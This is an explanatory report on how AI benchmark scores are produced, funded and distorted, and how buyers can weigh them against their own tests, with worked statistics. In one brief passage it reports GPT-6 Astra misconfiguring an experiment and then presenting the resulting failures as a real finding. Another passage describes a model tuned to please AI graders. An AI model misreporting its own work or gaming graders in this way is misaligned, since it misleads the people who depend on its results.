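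Even a small revision can help some models and hurt others. For version 4.1, Cursor changed the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time. Grok 4.7 gained 2.3 points at extra high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost between 1 and 5 points at every effort level. The longer time limit is a plausible innocent explanation, and Gemini 4 Argon gained more than Grok did at high effort. But because the tasks are hidden, outsiders can't verify the reason.

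Changes to the harness also make new scores hard to compare with older ones. According to LLMReference, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 notes that Cursor attributed part of the model's score to improvements in Cursor's own prompts and harness. Cursor's customers still benefit from those improvements.

Publication also gives developers a reason to train their models on short, vague requests that affect many files, like those in CursorBench. That could help programmers, who write such requests, but it would make CursorBench a less independent check on whether the models had improved.

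### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is a more open test from a company that also sells models. Released in September 2025, it covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, so outsiders can test models on them.

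Those graders rated work from Claude Opus 4.1, a competitor's model, as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons, a higher share than OpenAI's own GPT-5 received. OpenAI published the result anyway, which made the benchmark more credible.

More recent scores also put OpenAI behind. Cursor's Grok 4.7 page lists GDPval ratings of 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1, 1,695 for Grok 4.7 and 1,542 for GPT-6 Astra. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the gap between two competitors into an expected win rate:

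expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The 193-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra means a grader should prefer Fable's work about 75% of the time. These ratings don't show how either model compares with a human professional, which OpenAI's original measure was designed to show. Their format matches Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which an AI model grades, so the ratings probably don't come from human experts.

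GDPval and CursorBench have nearly opposite strengths. Experts in the work being tested write and grade GDPval's tasks, and part of the test is public. But the tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas professionals spend much of their time finding out what a client wants. CursorBench tests some of that skill, but it covers only one occupation and is mostly not public.

### The FrontierMath dispute

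A company can also influence a benchmark by paying someone else to write it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write the problems. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had funded the work and that the two organizations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

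Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and conceded that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark, including solutions, but said that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set for its own checks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

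The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The December result came from an earlier version of the model that used more computing power, and OpenAI said it had since optimized o3 for speed and practical use. Epoch AI also used a newer set of problems. Given these differences, the lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that the arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because hard benchmarks are expensive and somebody has to pay for them. The real fault was that the mathematicians and the public learned too late who was paying and what the sponsor could see. A written ban on training on the problems, a set held back from the start, and prompt disclosure would have removed most of the grounds for suspicion, though the sponsor would still have influenced what kind of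 problems to commission.

### A model of benchmark capture

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a formal argument that companies have an incentive to exert exactly that kind of influence. A benchmark gives each task a weight. If a firm puts effort ℓ into influencing the design, the weight of a task becomes

new weight = original weight + λ × ℓ × a

Here a is 1 if the task suits the firm and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is how easily the benchmark's designers can be influenced. The firm earns a reward that depends on its score, and pays for the influence and for any work on its model. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the incentive to influence the design grows with the commercial stakes and with λ. They add that leaving a task out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and that omission is probably the more common method.

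Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of task. One firm's model passes 70% of the large rewrites and 40% of the small repairs, and its rival's model does the reverse. With equal weights, both models score 55%. If the first firm gets the weight of the rewrites raised to 70%, its model scores 61% and its rival's scores 49%. Each percentage point of weight shifted to the rewrites adds 0.3 points to the first model's score. If each point of score is worth $1 million in sales, the firm would pay up to $300,000 to shift the weight by one percentage point, and up to $600,000 if each point of score were worth $2 million.

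The argument assumes that the firm knows which tasks suit it, that it can sway designers, and that a higher score brings a higher reward. The proof also assumes that weights affect the level of a firm's score. The example shows that this is reasonable, but the paper's equations link weights only to how precisely a benchmark distinguishes between models. The paper's data concern the pay of expert evaluators, so they don't show how often or how much companies influence benchmarks.

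A company that owns the benchmark doesn't have to persuade anyone, so under the model, CursorBench and GDPval should be especially vulnerable. Yet Composer 2.5 came 73rd of 81 entries on CursorBench 4.0, and OpenAI's models trail on GDPval. One likely reason is that a distorted test would mislead the company's own engineers. The model leaves out this risk and the risk to the company's reputation if outsiders notice. Neither risk protects against subtler choices, such as which settings to compare or when to retire a test.

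Esposito and Zhang also argue that private firms spend too little on good benchmarks because most of the benefit goes to other people. Internal use may ease this problem, since a company that needs the test for its own product gets more of the benefit and so has more reason to pay for careful work.

Esposito and Zhang also recommend keeping a benchmark's current tasks secret but publishing its procedures to make the owner accountable. Cursor could keep every task hidden and still disclose how many there are, how often the grader agrees with human experts, and how it decides which tasks to replace.

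### Who pays the independent testers?

Outside testers have less reason to favor one developer, but they also need money and access. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that relies mainly on philanthropic grants and also accepts commissions, including one from OpenAI for FrontierMath. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking to customers that include AI developers, and says nobody can pay for a place on its public leaderboards. Arena raised $100 million from investors in 2025 and began selling evaluations to the developers it ranks. A tester that loses a large developer's goodwill may also lose revenue, though none of this shows that a tester has changed a score for money.

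Testers can buy access to a released model, but to test one before its release they need the developer's permission, and the developer decides how much time they get. An early test can also serve the developer's marketing. Carnegie Mellon's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real World LLM Coding Abilities* reports that the startup Inception Labs asked the university's researchers to test an unreleased model because it wanted to show that the model was fast and good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes what can go wrong when a developer gets many such tests and only has to publish one.

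Independent testers are most useful when developers test under different conditions or leave information out of their reports. Artificial Analysis put Composer 2.5 and its rivals on one scale and measured what each cost. It also found that Grok 4.5 gave false answers to 54% of the relevant questions in its test of factual reliability, up from 25% for the previous Grok. Handy AI notes that SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5 without a model card, so buyers would have had little other information about it.

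Testing AI models well is expensive and difficult. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can create meaningful tests of the best models. Testers therefore sometimes rely on other people's results. For example, Epoch AI includes CursorBench on its site and explains there that the scores come from Cursor's leaderboard. Someone who sees only the chart could easily mistake Cursor's own measurements for an independent check.

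## How to weigh a headline score against tests on your own work

A buyer can confirm that a headline score is accurate and still not know how useful the model will be. The most direct evidence on usefulness comes from researchers who judged AI systems' work as people normally judge a colleague's.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge, or add to the official code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

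The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect result. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate was 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, some for poor code quality and others for failing to fix the fault or breaking something else. METR got a very similar result when it counted as accepted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so finishing touches alone do not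 explain the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR did not allow for uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human repairs, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A model with 34% of its attempts accepted could have an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where the tests rejected a valid repair, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

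The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this depended on which models it included. Today's models are far more capable than those in the study, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's benchmark score would not reliably predict its acceptance rate.

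Newer data suggest that AI-assisted programmers are getting more work accepted. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex tool between April 2025 and June 2026. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated those hours, and the count leaves out rejected changes. The contributors were working on an AI coding tool, so they may have been unusually good at using one.

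### Epoch AI tests models on its own jobs

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. Models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

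*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The models may have met the easier criteria and missed the ones that mattered most, so the score does not mean they could do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. An editor who didn't check the setup could have published a false result.

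In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two had the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Both statements could be true because they may describe different work, but a buyer should not take the advertisement as a promise about every professional task.

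Epoch AI is one small research organization, and its own staff chose the tasks and set the standard. They removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organization now partly automates that step. If that task had stayed in with a perfect score and all tasks counted equally, the leaders' average would have risen to about 68%. The standard is also deliberately strict. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria might still save someone time, depending on how long the mistakes take to find and fix.

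### Rankings predict better than levels

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural design, at least as well as a paid professional. People judge the results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the index scores of three models that were also scored on the hardest part of Cognition's FrontierCode. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) explains that this benchmark measures whether a maintainer would merge the code. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* lists the FrontierCode scores, which Anthropic reported.

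| Model | FrontierCode, hardest tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, although most of the freelance projects have little to do with repairing software. Their percentages differ considerably. Three models are too few to prove much, since two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order one time in six. But Epoch AI's October test adds support, because open-weight models, which generally trail the leaders on public benchmarks, struggled there even with clearly defined tasks.

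A small lead in an overall ranking is weak evidence that a model leads in a particular field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its release, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but they called it bad at software engineering. A company that chose a coding tool by overall rank might have picked the wrong model both times.

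Some qualities barely affect a score. Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback he saw on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. People who post opinions about a new model are not a random sample of its users. Mowshowitz himself thinks the model is extremely good at hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wants, and is good at producing work that an AI grader will like. OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with". If Mowshowitz is right about AI graders, a private test that uses one could overrate the model just as a public benchmark would.

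### Public scores make the shortlist, private tests decide

A Microsoft article recommends the common practice of using benchmarks to make a shortlist, then testing those models on your own work to choose one. The evidence so far supports using benchmarks for the shortlist when the gaps between scores are large. The article also claims that a benchmark that didn't test your own use "carries no information about it", which would make benchmarks useless even for a shortlist, and the evidence contradicts this.

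The main danger at this stage is dropping the best choice. A buyer who keeps only the top three models in an overall ranking may miss one that is better in the buyer's field or nearly as good at a much lower price. Mowshowitz judged that for most purposes Fable 5.2, then the newest and highest-scoring Claude model, would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer is therefore safer ranking models on benchmarks from the relevant field, keeping any that score close to the leader, and including at least one cheap model.

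Microsoft says that five to ten test tasks are enough to start with. That many may expose an obvious failure, but they are too few to choose between two good models. Suppose that on each task there is a 20% chance that only the better model succeeds and a 10% chance that only the worse one does, so the better model's true lead is 10 points. On ten tasks, the better model would score higher 62% of the time, tie 20% of the time and score lower 18% of the time. On 100 tasks, it would score lower only about 3% of the time.

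Private tests also get less review than public ones. Often one person writes the tasks, grades the answers and reports the result. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their own projects had already merged, so even experts can disagree about the same piece of work. A second person grading the answers would expose some of this disagreement before it affected the choice of model.

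Bias towards the model a company already uses is harder to notice. The company has spent months adjusting its instructions and tools to suit that model, and Microsoft warns that instruction files which worked with one model may stop working after a switch. A test that puts a new model into the old setup therefore partly measures how similar it is to the old model. Testers can have loyalties too. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, says that he likes Claude and that his whole agent runs on Anthropic's models. His praise for OpenAI's model is more credible because it goes against his stated preference, but few company tests include such a statement.

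The choice of tasks can bias a test in either direction. If a team collects tasks that the incumbent failed, almost any other model will look good. If it reuses a regression test made up of tasks the incumbent passes, a new model can hardly win. Tasks from real failures are useful for improving a product, but a fair comparison needs a random sample of ordinary work. The team should also spend the same limited amount of time adapting the setup to each new model. The cost of switching is a legitimate reason to stay with the incumbent, but it should affect only the final decision, not the test scores.

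A small test can be useful even when it can't identify the most accurate model. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with 63 runs for each model.

| Model | Successful runs | Cost of all 63 runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |

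A difference of one run means nothing, but Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5. A Rails team that found all three acceptable could choose on price and speed without knowing which was most accurate.

### A worked decision

Buyers who have a private result can combine it with the public score, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The numbers in the following example are invented.

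Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on a public coding benchmark. The buyer expects only part of that lead to carry over to the company's own work, because the benchmark covers different projects and A's developer may have tuned the model to it. The buyer's best guess is that A will lead by 2 points on that work, with a standard deviation of 5. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 34% chance that B is better for this company, so a 5-point deficit is a poor reason to leave B off the shortlist. If B were 20 points behind, with the same fraction of the lead carrying over and the same standard deviation, the chance would be about 5%.

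The company then runs both models on 200 of its own tasks. B alone succeeds on 22 of them and A alone succeeds on 10. On the other 168, both succeed or both fail. B's lead is 12 tasks out of 200, or 6 points. The standard error of that lead is

e = √( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )

where b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one model solved, n is the number of tasks and d is the lead as a fraction. Here it is √((32/200 − 0.06²)/200), or about 2.8 points.

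To combine the two estimates, the buyer divides each one by the square of its uncertainty:

combined lead = (m/s² + d/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the lead the buyer expected from the public score and s is its standard deviation, and d and e are now in percentage points. Counting a lead for B as positive, m is −2, s is 5, d is 6 and e is 2.8:

(−2/25 + 6/7.8) / (1/25 + 1/7.8) ≈ 4.1 points

The standard deviation of the combined lead is 1/√(1/s² + 1/e²), or about 2.4 points. The combined lead is therefore 1.7 standard deviations above zero, so B has about a 95% chance of being the better model for this company. The private test receives about three quarters of the weight.

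With only 30 tasks and the same 6-point gap (just under two tasks), the standard error rises to 7.2 points. The public score then gets about two thirds of the weight, and the probability that B is better falls to 56%. The table shows how much changing each assumption on its own affects the answer.

| Assumption | Combined lead for B | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with 200 tasks | 4.1 points | 95% |
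| The buyer expects A's whole 5-point lead to carry over | 3.4 points | 92% |
| The buyer's expectation has a standard deviation of 2, not 5 | 0.7 points | 67% |
| Many tasks are alike, so 200 tell the buyer only as much as 100 | 2.9 points | 83% |
| The test setup favors B by 3 points | 1.8 points | 77% |
| The test has 30 tasks | 0.6 points | 56% |

The standard deviation of the buyer's expectation matters more here than the expected lead. A standard deviation of 2 would mean that public leads are a very reliable guide to the company's own results. A company that has tested several pairs of models can check how reliable they are by comparing the public leads with the leads on its own tasks. Noise in the company's own tests will cause some of the differences, so the company should allow for it before deciding how much to trust the public score. A company without such a history has to guess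 the standard deviation, and should check whether a different guess would change its decision.

More tasks would reduce the noise but would not remove a bias in the setup. If B is the incumbent and its carefully adjusted instructions add 3 points to its score, they will still add 3 points after 2,000 tasks, and the company will have become more confident in a lead that is 3 points too large.

A better model can still be a worse purchase. On 10,000 tasks a month, a 4-point lead means about 400 more successes. If each is worth $5, B brings in $2,000 more a month. But if B also costs 30 cents more per task, the company spends an extra $3,000 and should buy A. When neither model is clearly better, as in the 30-task result, the company could choose the cheaper one or run more tasks, depending on how much a wrong choice would cost.

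### Questions to ask of a headline score

Readers need to know where a public score came from before they can sensibly weigh it against their own tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to report their methods, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Readers can use the following questions to look for much of the same information.

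- Did the company test the version it sells? Meta's early Llama 4 ranking came from a model that customers couldn't download. Chan adds that one product name can cover a series of models, and that companies sometimes replace a capable version with a cheaper, weaker one.
- Was the harness the one customers will use? The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the Center for AI Safety had also given the newer models better agent software. Some of the gain may have come from that.
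- How many attempts did the model get, and what did they cost? In the Rails test, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of runs but solved 95% of the tasks at least once. Even a single attempt can be impractical. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that Fable 5.2's top score on one index took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.
- What is the margin of error? A small lead may be noise. In ISED's example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%.
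- Who wrote the test? Its authors decide which work counts. Kan and colleagues deliberately left government and real estate out of their benchmark because they wanted to cover the fields where the best models would have the most impact. An estate agent can learn little from it.
- Has anyone else run it or checked the tasks? An outside run can expose favorable settings, and a review can find broken tasks. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.
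- What did the company leave out? The announcement may omit benchmarks on which the model did badly, a rival's newest version, or qualities that no benchmark covers, such as whether people like working with it.

The margin of error matters most when the scores are close, and the harness matters most when the test involves an agent. Changing only the harness has moved ARC-AGI-3 scores by tens of points. If a company doesn't answer one question, its score still has some value, but the buyer has reason to expect less of the lead to carry over to their own work. In the worked example, the buyer would lower the expected lead or increase its standard deviation.

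### The same questions for a private test

A company should ask similar questions of its own test, although the likely mistakes are different.

| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
| Will we use exactly the versions and settings we tested? | A developer may update a model without changing its name, and a cheaper setting may perform worse. |
| Did each model run in our product, with equal time to adapt the setup? | Otherwise the incumbent benefits from months of earlier adjustments. |
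| Did each model get the same number of attempts, and did we record cost and time? | Rerunning only one model's failures gives it an unfair advantage. |
| On how many tasks did the models get different results? | Those tasks determine the lead and much of its uncertainty. |
| Who chose the tasks, and from what work? | A collection of the incumbent's failures or successes is not a fair sample. |
| Has a second person graded some answers without knowing which model wrote them? | One grader may have unusual standards or a favorite supplier. |
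| What have we left out or removed? | The test may lack rare but costly cases, and dropping tasks after seeing the results can change the winner. |

Companies also need to repeat the test, because a result for one pair of models soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends choosing real tasks that people do regularly and checking from time to time how much AI has improved at them. But if a team keeps adjusting its product until it passes the same 200 tasks, those tasks gradually become less useful as a test, just as an overused public benchmark does. To reduce this risk, the team can set some tasks aside for the final comparison and replace them after several rounds.

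### Buyers, journalists, investors and regulators

Buyers should usually give the most weight to a test on their own work, if the test is large enough. A person choosing a chatbot for occasional use can try two for a week, since a poor choice would do little harm. A hospital or bank has reason to pay for hundreds of tasks, independent graders and a trial with users. When a good test would cost more than the likely benefit of choosing the better model, buyers can reasonably rely on public scores and price.

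A journalist has no single workload to test, because readers use AI for different things. Independent runs and comparisons under the same conditions therefore deserve the most weight. A benchmark score can support the claim that "the model repaired 80% of 500 faults in 12 Python projects", but not the much larger claim that "the model can do 80% of a programmer's job". If the difference between two models' scores is within the margin of error, the accurate headline is that they tied, even if one company claims it won.

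An investor needs to know whether customers will pay for the product and keep using it. First place on a benchmark may not last long enough to matter. According to Hong, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index on October 23, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced them by November 17. Results over several releases and the cost per successful task are both more informative than one launch. An investor can also ask to see customers' private tests, but the company will probably suggest its happiest customers, so choosing some customers independently would give a fairer picture.

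Regulators need to know how safe a system is in absolute terms, so they should give little weight to its rank. They also have to consider people who try repeatedly to misuse it. If a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting it at least once. The single-attempt score would make that risk look small. ISED recommends stating whether a test represents one attempt or hundreds, and suggests that evaluators share sensitive details they can't publish with trusted bodies such as governments. A regulator can therefore demand evidence that a buyer or journalist will never see, including the developer's private results. Because the developer benefits from a reassuring result, the regulator also needs an independent tester with its own hidden tasks and enough time to try to make the system fail.
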